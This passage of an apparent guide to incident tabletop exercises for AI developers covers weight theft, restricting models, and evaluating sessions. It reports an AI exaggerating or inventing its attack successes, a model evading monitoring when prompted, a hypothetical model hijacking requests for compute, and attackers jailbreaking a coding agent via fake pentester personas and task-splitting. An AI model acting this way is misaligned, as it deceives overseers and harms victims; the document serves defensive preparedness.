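With this power, the engineer might cut the connection when nothing is wrong. If she did so for an hour every week, the company would lose about 50 hours of outside transfers a year. It could limit the damage by letting her disconnect for one hour, after which the head of security would have to extend the cut or end it. The executive would still have a say over a long shutdown, but the copying would not continue while someone tried to wake him.

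All these delays are invented, and a company should replace them with times from a live drill. Detection time in particular is a poor guide to the rest of the response. Infobae reports that after Cathedral's intrusion, Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before it received Cathedral's report. Anthropic cut off access the same day, but the testers had already read the transcripts.

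### When the copy is complete

In the last hour of the exercise, the facilitator tells the players that the whole weights file has been stolen. If the players stopped the copying in time, the facilitator presents the theft as a separate scenario in which the alert arrived at 6 a.m.

Someone in the exercise will probably ask what the company can reset. Changing a stolen password locks the thief out of the company's computers, but he can run stolen weights on his own machines. Withdrawing the original model would only take it away from legitimate users. A better model next year would lower the price a rival might pay for the copy, but the copy would still be just as useful for planning an attack.

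A thief can't use stolen weights if the file was encrypted and the key stayed safe, so the players should ask early whether the key was also stolen. The developer can replace any access keys the intruder might have seen. It can also strengthen the safeguards on its released model, because the thief can search the stolen copy for weaknesses that the original shares.

The head of security should have the engineers isolate the affected machines and copy their memory and logs before anything else, since the engineers' first impulse may be to wipe the machines and restore the service. This holds even if copying the data keeps the tests offline for another day. Cloud providers often delete logs on a schedule, so someone has to ask them to keep the logs longer. The evaluator checks whether a named person took on this task, since everyone may assume that the provider is already keeping the logs.

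Speed still matters after 5.57, because the stolen file may stay for some hours in the storage that received it, and the company that runs that storage could freeze it. The police may be able to arrange this faster than the developer's lawyer can. This is a strong reason to call the authorities before the investigation is complete, even though a false alarm would embarrass the company and the law may allow it several days to report. The players should agree on who makes the call and what that person may disclose. "We may have lost the weights of our newest model, and this is where they went" is enough for a first conversation.

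Other developers need to know how the intruder got in. According to Infobae, Cathedral entered through flaws in sales and personnel software that thousands of companies use, so a rival could be exposed to the same attack that night. The lawyer may object that a warning would admit fault or help a competitor, but the developer can share the flaw and the signs of intrusion, directly or through the channels in CISA's information-sharing playbook, without revealing anything about the model. The evaluator asks the head of security to find the phone number for their counterpart at another developer, and times the search.

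The safety team, meanwhile, has to estimate what the model can do without its safeguards. It first needs to know which version the thief took, because an early version may never have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Tests of the finished product are a poor guide, since the thief can train the refusals away and won't face account bans or monitoring. The team should look for tests that colleagues ran with the safeguards removed and say where none exist.

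A useful first estimate would cover which kinds of harm the stolen model makes easier, for whom, and how soon. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to look for them and warn the software makers before the thief exploits them. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, health officials need to know, although they will have fewer quick remedies.

The thief also needs hardware to run the model, and holding a 2-terabyte model in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group might have to rent them, so cloud companies could watch for suspicious customers, but a state probably has its own. Governments lose much of their influence once a model runs outside its developer's control. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a similar loss in a misuse scenario, where players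 lost their leverage over a model's developer when an equally capable model with openly available weights appeared.

Participants are most likely to disagree about public disclosure. The police may want silence while they trace the file, and publicity could attract buyers. But hospitals and software companies can't prepare for a threat nobody has told them about, and a journalist already has the story. A publicly traded company must also consider its shareholders. Paying the seller to keep quiet would achieve little, because nobody could verify that he had deleted every copy.

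The players can separate the warning from the announcement by giving hospitals and software makers the technical details that morning and delaying the public statement for a few hours if the police have a specific reason. The evaluator records the reason and who agreed to the delay, because a company can easily prolong a delay meant to help the police until the news is less embarrassing.

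## Rehearsing the restriction or withdrawal of a dangerous model

A developer may have to restrict or withdraw a model because staff find a dangerous capability in testing or because someone seriously misuses the model after release. In either case, the developer has to decide how far to restrict the model before all the evidence is in. The cases differ mainly in who is affected. Delaying a release mostly costs the developer money, whereas withdrawing a released model can also disrupt users who depend on it, such as hospitals.

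### The choice of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list of the measures open to a developer. They did not rank the measures by speed, cost or reversibility, but their descriptions support a rough comparison:

| Correction | Speed | Cost to customers who depend on the model | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block suspected users | Minutes, once staff know the accounts | Low, unless a blocked account serves many other people | Yes |
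| Admit only vetted users | Minutes if a list exists, days if someone has to draw one up | High for everyone left off the list | Yes |
| Limit the number of requests | Minutes | Moderate, since heavy users slow down or stop | Yes |
| Filter answers or switch off a function, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours, if the developer has already built the control | Small for most, total for a product that needs the function | Yes |
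| Retrain the model to refuse certain requests or lose a skill | Days to weeks, including tests | Low if it works, though other skills may suffer | Yes, if the developer keeps the old version |
| Prohibit a high-stakes use | Immediate on paper, slow to enforce | High for the prohibited use | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Very high without a substitute | Yes, but customers may have left |
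| Delete the model | Hours | Very high and permanent | No |

A developer can reverse most of these measures, but not the harm that prompted them. If a user has already circulated the design of a pathogen, closing the account will not retrieve it. Limiting access to vetted users may still stop others from getting similar help while engineers look for a lasting fix.

Withdrawal also becomes harder the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could build products on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that many products depend on. They recommend agreeing on substitutes in advance with customers whose work affects people's safety. A substitute could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts that guarantee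 a minimum level of service should also make an exception for emergencies, or the developer will come under pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic rule cuts off most users once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down on her own authority, as the playbook allows. The model turns out to have been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. The drawback of letting so many people and programs stop a model is false alarms, so O'Brien and colleagues would require little evidence for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and much more for a shutdown.

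Customers, cloud companies and government agencies also need to know what the developer would do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which all of them would file plans saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then look for conflicts. For example, a hospital group might plan to switch to a rival's model while the rival planned to withdraw that model for the same reason. Companies that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond. Mengesha expects them to resist, since written triggers limit their freedom to decide later. The organisers of an exercise could try the idea with little effort by collecting a one-page plan from each participant and comparing the plans before the session.

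A playbook can also set the order of decisions for the first 72 hours:

- In the first six hours, staff save the logs, the exact version of the model and the full record of what it did. They write down what they saw separately from what they think it means, and pause the affected use where they can.
- By the end of the first day, an outside evaluator examines the evidence, since the developer has a strong motive to find a harmless explanation.
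- On the second day, technical experts assess how far the problem could spread, and government officials decide which costs the public should bear.
- On the third day, the developer and the officials announce what they have restricted, who is investigating and when they will next report. They hold back details that would help someone repeat the incident.

The government would step in sooner under the 48-hour plan by Wasil and colleagues described earlier. A fixed timetable has limits, because the victims of a continuing attack need a warning long before the third day, while a capability may take weeks to assess. The playbook needs a rule for what staff may do with the model during such an assessment.

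### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply such a rule in August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

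On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model, but did not say when it had first told the government.

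On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. It was acting partly out of caution about Astra and partly in response to its agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams receive an alert if monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

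OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at first. Approved defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and other users would get a version with stricter refusals and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could wrongly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

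When OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration attacks, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An internal advisory group advised on whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try.

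The evidence for the Critical level required some interpretation. Astra first broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours, but experts found that the test version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI does not describe this as a dispute, and the two groups used different tests. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's result or only the first browser test could reasonably have doubted that the model was so dangerous.

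### Exercise one: a capability found in testing

The following exercise borrows this uncertainty but invents the details. It takes three hours and covers the first 50 hours after the discovery. The seven players are the leaders of two testing teams, the head of security, the product manager, a lawyer, the person who deals with the government, and the executive who can postpone a launch. They have three objectives:

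- Before anyone discusses the launch, the players decide which security rules apply to the model while its level is uncertain.
- The executive sets a launch condition that the model could fail.
- The players agree on what to tell the government, when, and who will do it.

Only the facilitator knows that the model can break into the public version of a well-protected browser in about one attempt in 20.

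The exercise opens with an ambiguous result. In one of 20 attempts, each lasting 30 hours, the model broke into a browser without human help. An engineer then notices that this browser lacked one of the public version's defences. The company's threshold refers to "well-protected" software, so the lawyer can argue that the result does not meet it.

He may be right, but the players can tighten security without settling the question. A good response is to save the records, move the model to isolated machines and stop any work that needs an internet connection. If the alarm proves false, the company will have lost a few days of work. A poor response is to spend half an hour debating what "well-protected" means while 300 employees keep using the model with internet access. The facilitator can show the effect of the delay by reading out, every ten minutes, how many internal tasks the model has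 started.

At hour 20, the leader of the second testing team objects. Her team attacked the public version of the browser ten times last week without success, and she thinks the missing defence explains everything. The executive will be tempted to treat this as one vote for and one against, but ten failures prove less than they seem to. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate that *n* failures in a row leave plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

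highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures, this is 26%, so the second team's result is compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, the team would need 59 failures in a row. Even at a 5% rate, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Someone should ask the team leaders how many failures would change the first team's mind and how many successes would convince the second. The players do not need to know the formula to discuss this. If neither leader can answer, more testing will probably not end the argument. The summary for the executive should explain why the teams disagree rather than just call the evidence "mixed".

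At hour 30, the product manager points out that the launch is in 12 days and that a competitor plans to release a model the same week. He offers to run all 59 tests first. With ten running at a time, this takes six rounds of 30 hours, or seven and a half days, which just fits the schedule.

The plan only works if all 59 tests fail, but the executive may well accept the offer because it sounds responsible. At the true success rate, which only the facilitator knows, there is a 95% chance that at least one test will succeed. If one does, the company will have less than five days to build and check safeguards. OpenAI took almost four weeks with Astra, even though it had already begun to tighten security after the attack on Hugging Face.

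The executive could postpone the launch, or release the model on time but reserve its advanced security functions for vetted users. A restricted release needs its own test, since a model that usually refuses to attack a browser can still attack one if a user finds the right wording. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of deliberately difficult requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, so about one in 12 got past the model's refusals. OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards for the test. A good launch condition would state how many such requests may succeed with all safeguards on, and who will check. If the executive says only that the launch will go ahead "if the team is comfortable", the evaluator should mark the objective as missed.

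At hour 50, an official from a government testing institute calls the company about an unrelated meeting. Before hanging up, she asks whether there is anything she should know about the new model. The inject is designed to make the person who takes the call answer immediately, because a group that has all day will usually wait for better evidence.

The company may have good reasons to wait before telling the government. A false alarm may make officials less attentive next time, and thieves would learn from a leak that the weights are worth stealing. But the institute may need weeks to arrange its own tests, and the government can't prepare its networks for a danger it doesn't know about. A good answer would be that one test suggests a serious capability, another team disagrees, the company has isolated the model, and someone will call back that afternoon to arrange access. Saying that testing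 is going well would be a poor answer and would look much worse later.

The exercise should bring out a disagreement about the burden of proof. The product manager will probably expect the testers to show that the model is dangerous, while the testers will probably expect the manager to show that it is safe. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it put the burden on those who wanted to continue. Companies have some reason not to do this for every decision. If every doubtful result postponed a launch, managers might order fewer tests, and testers might hesitate to report such results. A company can reduce this problem by tightening security on weak evidence but requiring stronger evidence before it cancels a launch. It should write down both standards before it is under pressure to meet a launch date.

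### Exercise two: misuse after release

In September 2025, Anthropic dealt with a serious case of misuse, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group it called GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

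The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It later improved its detection of such attacks. Almost everything publicly known about the response comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check how soon the warnings arrived or whether they helped.

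The exercise starts from these facts and adds two complications that Anthropic did not report: blocking the accounts fails, and hospitals turn out to depend on the same model. The players are the head of misuse investigations, an engineer who can change access to the model, a customer manager, a lawyer, an executive, an official from the national cybersecurity agency and someone from a company that sells software to hospitals. If possible, people from outside the developer should play the last two roles.

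The exercise begins with 14 accounts that opened in the same week and send several requests a second. Their users claim to be testing a client's network. The engineer can block all 14 in a minute. The head of investigations wants to watch them for a day, because blocking them would alert the attackers and their activity may reveal further victims. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that watching is sometimes the better choice, but a developer that watches lets its own model continue the attack. Players who choose to watch should set a time limit and name an event that would end the wait, such as an attempt to copy data out of a real company. Players who choose to block should save the accounts' records.

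Two hours later, a chemical manufacturer reports an intruder in its network and asks what the developer knows. In the logs, the model claims to have stolen an administrator's password and created a hidden account. The lawyer wants to verify this before anyone passes it on. He has more than legal reasons for caution, because Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. But the manufacturer can check its own accounts within minutes, much faster than the developer can from outside. The best response is to send the relevant records immediately and label them as the model's unconfirmed claims.

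Telling the manufacturer that the accounts are now blocked and the matter is closed would be a weaker response, because the intruders would lose their tool but still be inside the network. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for further operations.

That evening, the investigators find the same instructions coming from new accounts, one of which belongs to a genuine customer whose login the attackers have stolen. If staff take three hours to recognise an account and the attackers take 20 minutes to replace it, the attackers have access for 180 of every 200 minutes, or 90% of the time. Recognising accounts within one hour would reduce this only to 75%. If recognition still took three hours but new customers had to wait 24 hours for an identity check, the figure would fall to 11%, at least until the attackers stole more logins or used accounts they had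 prepared earlier. Players who respond by hiring more reviewers have probably not noticed how quickly the attackers replace accounts.

In a similar hypothetical attack, Tech Policy Press (2024) suggests that the developer block known attackers and, if it can't identify them, admit only vetted users. But attackers could break into vetted users' accounts, as the stolen login shows, and O'Brien and colleagues describe a company that withdraws its model completely for this reason. As a middle option, the players can switch off the model's ability to run programs and use other tools, which the attack depends on. The evaluator should ask the engineer whether the switch covers every way of reaching the model, because some safeguards don't. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring system for Astra cannot automatically pause a conversation when requests arrive through certain connections that do not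 link them together.

Just before the engineer uses the switch, the customer manager learns that 40 hospitals rely on the model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The hospitals buy the service from the software company, so they are not on the developer's customer list. Their checks need the tools that the engineer is about to disable, and the hospitals would need six hours to return to manual checks.

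A good response cuts off the tools immediately for everyone except the hospitals, which keep access only to the drug database, and only from network addresses that the software company confirms. The hospitals start preparing for manual checks straight away, in case the attackers get in through this exception. The executive then states what would end the exception, such as a single suspicious request from a hospital account. A full shutdown announced by e-mail with ten minutes' notice could injure patients. Leaving the tools on for everyone "because of the hospitals" would be just as bad, and perhaps more tempting, since the company would keep its revenue and have a humane reason to give.

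The players should end up disagreeing about who may weigh the hospitals' patients against the next victims of the attack. The head of investigations can estimate how many more companies the attackers will reach, but that does not entitle her to decide how much risk a patient should bear. The official has a better claim to make that decision, but she may need hours to consult her superiors while the attack continues. The playbook therefore has to specify what the developer does until she answers. It should also cover a government order, since the US government brought about the withdrawal of a released model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

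After the session, the developer can ask every company that resells its model which users would be in danger if they lost access. Resellers can also attach a code to each end user's requests, as OpenAI allows, so that the developer can block one person without cutting off the product's other users.

### If anyone can download the weights

Most of these options are unavailable once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for such open-weight models.

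Exercise two then has to start with the manufacturer's call instead of a cluster of suspicious accounts, because the developer has no accounts to watch. The developer also has no logs to send. The hospitals are better off than before if they run their own copy, because nobody can take it away from them in an emergency.

The players can still postpone the next version and ask websites to remove the file, though copies already downloaded will remain. They can also alert cloud companies and software makers, as they would after a theft of weights. If the developer also offers the model on its own servers, someone will probably suggest withdrawing it there to show that the company is taking the matter seriously. The facilitator should ask what harm this would prevent, since the attackers would still have their own copy.

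Developers that keep their weights private need to consider open-weight models too. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to learn how to bypass the safeguards of a more capable one. Restricting a model is also less useful when an equally capable open-weight model is available, as in the RAND exercise mentioned earlier.

For a company that plans to publish its weights, exercise one is more important than exercise two, because the launch is its last chance to apply most of the corrections. The facilitator can add a fifth inject in which the product manager proposes releasing the model on the company's own servers now and publishing the weights three months later. The delay would give the company time to see how people misuse the model while it can still respond. Someone should ask what evidence from those three months would lead the company to cancel publication,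 and the executive should write down the answer before the launch.

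## Running the session, judging the result and following it up

Suppose the developer in the weight-theft exercise has since changed its playbook to let the on-call engineer cut an outside connection for one hour without asking anyone. It now repeats the exercise with eight new players to test whether the change works.

The model timetable in CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) would suit this exercise almost unchanged. It allows 20 minutes for the welcome and briefing, just over three hours for three modules with short breaks, and 20 minutes for the hotwash. The facilitators and evaluators meet for an hour before the exercise and half an hour after it. CISA also highly recommends refreshments because hungry players are less inclined to engage.

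### Ground rules and briefing

An engineer who admits that she has never opened the playbook may give the company its most useful finding of the day, but she takes a risk by saying so in front of an executive. UK Resilience Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context* complains that exercises too often follow a script nobody wants to challenge, and that pointing out a flaw can feel like personal criticism. The facilitator can reduce the risk by agreeing a few rules with the players at the start:

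- The evaluator records job titles, not names.
- Managers do not use anything said in the session for appraisals or discipline.
- Players may tell colleagues what the group learned, but not who said what.
- If someone mentions a real and present danger, such as an access key lying in a shared folder, the company fixes it that day, whatever the other rules say.

When a group has only one lawyer, the job title identifies that person as well as a name would. The promise about discipline therefore matters more than anonymity, and the executive should make it because they have the power to keep it.

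The facilitator also has to keep people outside the exercise from mistaking it for a real emergency. A player who calls the cloud provider to report a theft could set off a real response. CISA prints "Exercise ONLY" on its documents. The developer should do the same with every inject and give players a list of the only numbers they may call. Someone outside the exercise has to cover any participating engineer's real on-call shift.

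The briefing explains how to ask for information, how the scenario's clock works and which messages belong to the exercise. Confusion about the last point can spoil the results. *From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a cybersecurity exercise that 91 computing students played over three years. Some teams left e-mails unopened because they suspected the senders were attackers. Their caution was sensible, but they missed information that the designers had meant them to have.

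CISA prints the objectives in the players' manual, which is fine for training. In a test of the new playbook, the facilitator should tell players only the subject, because a player who reads the objective "someone with the authority cuts the connection" already knows what to do.

### What the facilitator has to decide

CISA describes a facilitator who "guides the players toward sound decisions". This suits training better than testing, because if the facilitator steers the group to the right answer, the evaluator can't tell whether the group would have reached it alone.

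Players will ask for facts that the scenario does not contain. If someone at the company could look up the fact, the facilitator supplies it and moves the clock forward by however long the search would take. If the designers forgot it, the facilitator invents a plausible answer and writes it down. Some questions would have no answer on the night of a real incident, and the evaluator should keep a list of them.

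Hints are harder to judge. At 3.05, for example, the players can explain the gap between the two transfer logs only by asking what the cloud provider's log measures. A hint after one minute would hide the fact that nobody had thought to ask. With no hint at all, the group might restore the connection and spend the rest of the session on a supposed false alarm. A study in the survey by Vykopal and colleagues finds that both kinds of mistake, which it calls errors of commission and of omission, can hold a group back.

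The instructors in the student exercise were supposed to help teams that were stuck, but found it hard to decide when to step in. Švábenský and colleagues suggest measuring how long teams normally need to reach each stage. A company that hasn't run the exercise before can set a time in advance, such as ten minutes of discussion, and give hints only about facts that a later inject depends on. The evaluator then marks the result as achieved with help.

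CISA lists control of "strong personalities" among a facilitator's skills, but in a company the difficulty is often rank. Once the executive says the transfer looks harmless, the engineer is unlikely to contradict him. The facilitator can call on the most junior person first and ask the executive beforehand to speak last. Alternatively, the scenario can make the executive unreachable, as in Hurley's example of a chief information officer who is in a lift.

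An executive who decides everything in an exercise may do the same in a real emergency, and a facilitator who keeps him quiet would conceal the problem. It may be best to let him behave as he likes in the first turn and remove him from the second, so the evaluator can see whether the others can decide without him.

A player may also reject the scenario. Suppose the engineer objects that the company limits outside connections to 100 megabits a second, so nobody could copy the weights in one night. If she is right, copying them would take about 44 hours instead of 4.4. The facilitator should write the objection where everyone can see it, ask someone to check the limit on the real system that week, and continue as if the limit had failed. If most of the room considers the scenario impossible, the designers have probably made a mistake, and switching to a reserve scenario will be more useful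 than arguing. A player who objects just as they have to make an unpleasant decision may be trying to avoid it, so the facilitator can ask for the decision first and discuss the objection afterwards.

At the end of each turn, the facilitator reads back what the group decided, who decided it and the time on the scenario's clock. This often starts another argument, because some players thought the group had discussed the matter but not yet decided it.

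### Measuring the response

Teams that share an objective may still disagree about what counts as success. *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, a FedScoop opinion article on joint exercises, describes how one team might count an alert as a success while another also expects investigation and containment. The incident-response company CYGNVS, which Hurley cites, recommends measures such as response time and correct escalation.

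A tabletop exercise can show how long the players take to recognise what an alert might mean, but it cannot measure how fast the company detects a theft, because the designers chose to send the alert at 2.00. The evaluator should time the players' recognition and everything that follows by the scenario's clock, since CISA's format lets players talk for as long as they need.

For each decision, evaluators who follow CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) note who made it, what prompted it, how the group reached it and what came of it. They do not prompt the players or answer their questions. Their sheet for the repeated weight-theft exercise might look like this, with invented entries:

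| Question | Standard set beforehand | Evaluator's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did someone say that weights might be leaving? | By 2.10 | 2.05, the engineer | Met |
| When did the head of security hear of it? | By 2.20 | 2.25; the engineer checked the logs first | Missed by 5 minutes |
| When did someone cut the connection? | By 2.30 | 3.55, on the executive's order | Missed by 85 minutes |
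| Did anyone open the playbook? | Before the decision | 3.20, the lawyer, looking for reporting deadlines | Met |
| Did the players follow it? | The engineer uses her authority to disconnect | Nobody read that page | Missed |
| Did a named person ask the provider to keep its logs? | By 3.00 | Two players each thought the other had asked | Missed |
| Which facts could nobody obtain? | None; list them | Whether the intruder also had the encryption key | To follow up |
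| Where did the facilitator help? | None; list it | Hint at 3.20 about the provider's log | Marked "with help" |

The group met the original objective by cutting the connection two hours before the copy would have been complete. But by 3.55 the thief had 1,088 gigabytes, or 54% of the file. If the engineer had used her new authority at 2.10, the thief would have had 300 gigabytes, or 15%.

The playbook entry shows why opening the playbook and following it need separate rows. The lawyer found the right document but closed it without learning the one fact that would have made a difference. When nobody could obtain a fact, the follow-up is often technical work, in this case building a record of where the encryption keys are and who has used them.

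Adding up the results into a single score would be a mistake, because prompt recognition of the theft could then make up for letting half the file be taken. Vykopal and colleagues describe a more elaborate method in which observers rate timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness as the players observe, orient themselves, decide and act, and software turns the ratings into a score. Rating accuracy separately from timeliness is still useful, because a fast decision can be wrong.

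Speed and activity can also be misleading measures of performance. In the 2023 run of the student exercise, one team took 30 minutes to visit the compromised website, compared with an average of 15.5, but it had dealt with four other tasks first. In the 2022 run, the team that completed the second-fewest tasks used its software tools second most often, so an evaluator who counted actions would have thought it was doing well.

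### The debrief, the report and the retest

For the hotwash, FEMA's *Hot Wash* recommends an experienced facilitator to keep the discussion brief and constructive. CISA's 20 minutes would give eight players two and a half minutes each, so it helps if they write down their answers first. Of the questions suggested by CoSN (2025), an American association for school technology, "What surprised you?" is probably the most productive, because a surprise usually means that someone was wrong about the plan.

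The facilitators and evaluators then compare notes without the players. CISA asks each of them for three strengths and three areas for improvement. This is a quick way to start, but a bad session may reveal nine problems and one strength, and the report should reflect that.

To write the report, the evaluators compare the discussion with the playbook and look for the cause of each departure from it. In the example, they ask the engineer why she waited for the executive and learn that she was on leave when the company announced her new authority by e-mail. Putting the rule in the alert would be a better remedy than sending another e-mail, because people would not have to remember, at 2 a.m., a rule they have never used. The engineer would read in the alert that she may disconnect for one hour and whom to call next.

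CISA expects a draft report three to four weeks after the exercise, a meeting about it in the fifth or sixth week and a final version within another two weeks. That is slow for a developer. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a report on this schedule might still have been a draft when customers got access. A developer should circulate the urgent problems the day after the exercise and leave the analysis for later. The full report should also list which systems the exercise covered and what it left out, as the FedScoop article recommends for joint exercises.

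The improvement plan turns the findings into tasks. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) asks for corrective actions that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Raise awareness of the playbook" fails on most counts. For the engineer's authority, a usable entry would be:

- **Action:** add the authority to disconnect, and the number to call, to the text of the alert.
- **Person responsible:** the head of security.
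- **Deadline:** two weeks after the exercise.
- **Retest:** within six weeks, an on-call engineer who did not play receives the alert on a copied system and has five minutes to disconnect it.

The person responsible for a change needs the power to make it. If the head of security has to ask another team to edit the alert, that team's manager is the better choice. The retest should involve someone new because the eight players now know the answer. It also needs a date from the start, because a company can easily record an action as complete once someone has edited a document, and recommendations can go unimplemented for years, as some from Exercise Cygnus did.

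### What a few sessions can show

Suppose the company runs the exercise four times, and in three of those runs the engineer waits for permission she does not need. Four runs are far too few to justify reporting a failure rate of 75%, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about 19% to 99%.

The lower limit is the rate *p* at which four runs would produce at least three failures only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which they would produce no more than three failures only 2.5% of the time:

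lower limit: 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.19

upper limit: 1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99

Even four failures in four runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 40%, and no failures in four runs with a rate of 60%. With 30 failures in 40 runs, the interval would shrink to about 59–87%. But no developer has 40 groups of people with the relevant authority, and using the same people again would measure what they remember from last time.

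The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure, which requires similar players and an unchanged scenario. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises met neither condition. Smith and colleagues list these players:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
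| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

RAND used earlier runs to adjust the scenario and the options and sharpen the discussion, so what happened in one run influenced the next. This makes differences between the runs hard to explain. Suppose the players had made some mistake in the first three runs and avoided it in the fourth, where everyone had government experience. That experience might have helped them, or the wording might have become clearer, and nobody could tell which afterwards. RAND also found some of its players through recommendations, which may have brought in people who think alike.

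These choices suited RAND's exploratory purpose. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends only once they have enough runs of a scenario. A company that wants to compare groups would have to keep the scenario fixed and choose similar players each time.

Even then, comparisons are difficult. The students in Brno played the same scenario in 2022 and 2023 with the same core instructors, but teams completed an average of 57% of the 14 original tasks in 2023, down from 71% in 2022. The students were different, most teams had three members instead of four, and the software had changed, any of which might have caused the fall.

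A few sessions are enough for findings that someone can check in another way. If one group can't find the cloud provider's emergency number, a colleague can check the playbook and add the number if it's missing, without needing a failure rate. But a claim that the company's engineers usually hesitate to disconnect a suspicious transfer would need many more runs, or records from real alerts.

### False reassurance

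Most of the errors so far would make a result uncertain. Others make a company look better prepared than it is.

Players know that they are in an exercise. They can disconnect an imaginary transfer without ruining a colleague's test run, and they play during working hours, when everyone is awake. An unannounced live drill removes some of this artificiality, but it disrupts people's work and sleep and can teach them to doubt real alarms. If a company holds one such drill a month and suffers one real attempt at theft a year, 12 of the 13 alarms are drills. Engineers therefore have to treat every alarm as real until someone they trust tells them otherwise. A less disruptive compromise is to announce the week of the drill but not the hour.

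The people who commission an exercise often answer for its result, so they may choose a scenario that the company will pass, whether or not they mean to. A company could meet the standard "before the copy is complete" at 5.50 a.m. with almost the whole file gone, even though the wording sounds strict. An outside evaluator can question the standard before the session and add an inject that the organisers haven't seen. Hiring one costs money, and the evaluator has to learn how the company works and see its unrepaired weaknesses. Players may speak less freely in front of a stranger, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year may write a kinder report than the company deserves.

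Even if the notes are accurate, editing may make the report vague. In CISA's procedure, the planning team comments on the draft, looks for consensus on its strengths and weaknesses, and discusses any "sensitivities". Some caution is justified, but a lawyer who fears that the report will be used in a lawsuit may propose changing "nobody knew who could disconnect the transfer" to "opportunities exist to clarify roles", and colleagues who were in the room may readily agree.

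The company can exclude the timeline of decisions from the negotiation and let people argue only about the interpretation. It can also have the evaluator record every later change to the draft and the reason for it, though this gives the lawyer more documents to worry about. The lawyer may prefer to commission the report personally so that legal privilege protects it, but then fewer people can read it, and the engineers who need it most may be excluded.

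Players can also leave an exercise more confident than their performance justifies. After the 2023 student exercise, 35 of 36 participants rated the scenario realistic and 29 found the exercise useful in practice. Yet their teams had completed, on average, only 57% of the original tasks, and five of the 12 teams never contacted the employees affected by the attack. The students may have judged the exercise correctly, but their feedback could not show whether they were ready for a real attack.

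Research on tabletop exercises does little to correct this. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and found that only three dealt with assessing participants or facilitators. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using a specific research method to do so.

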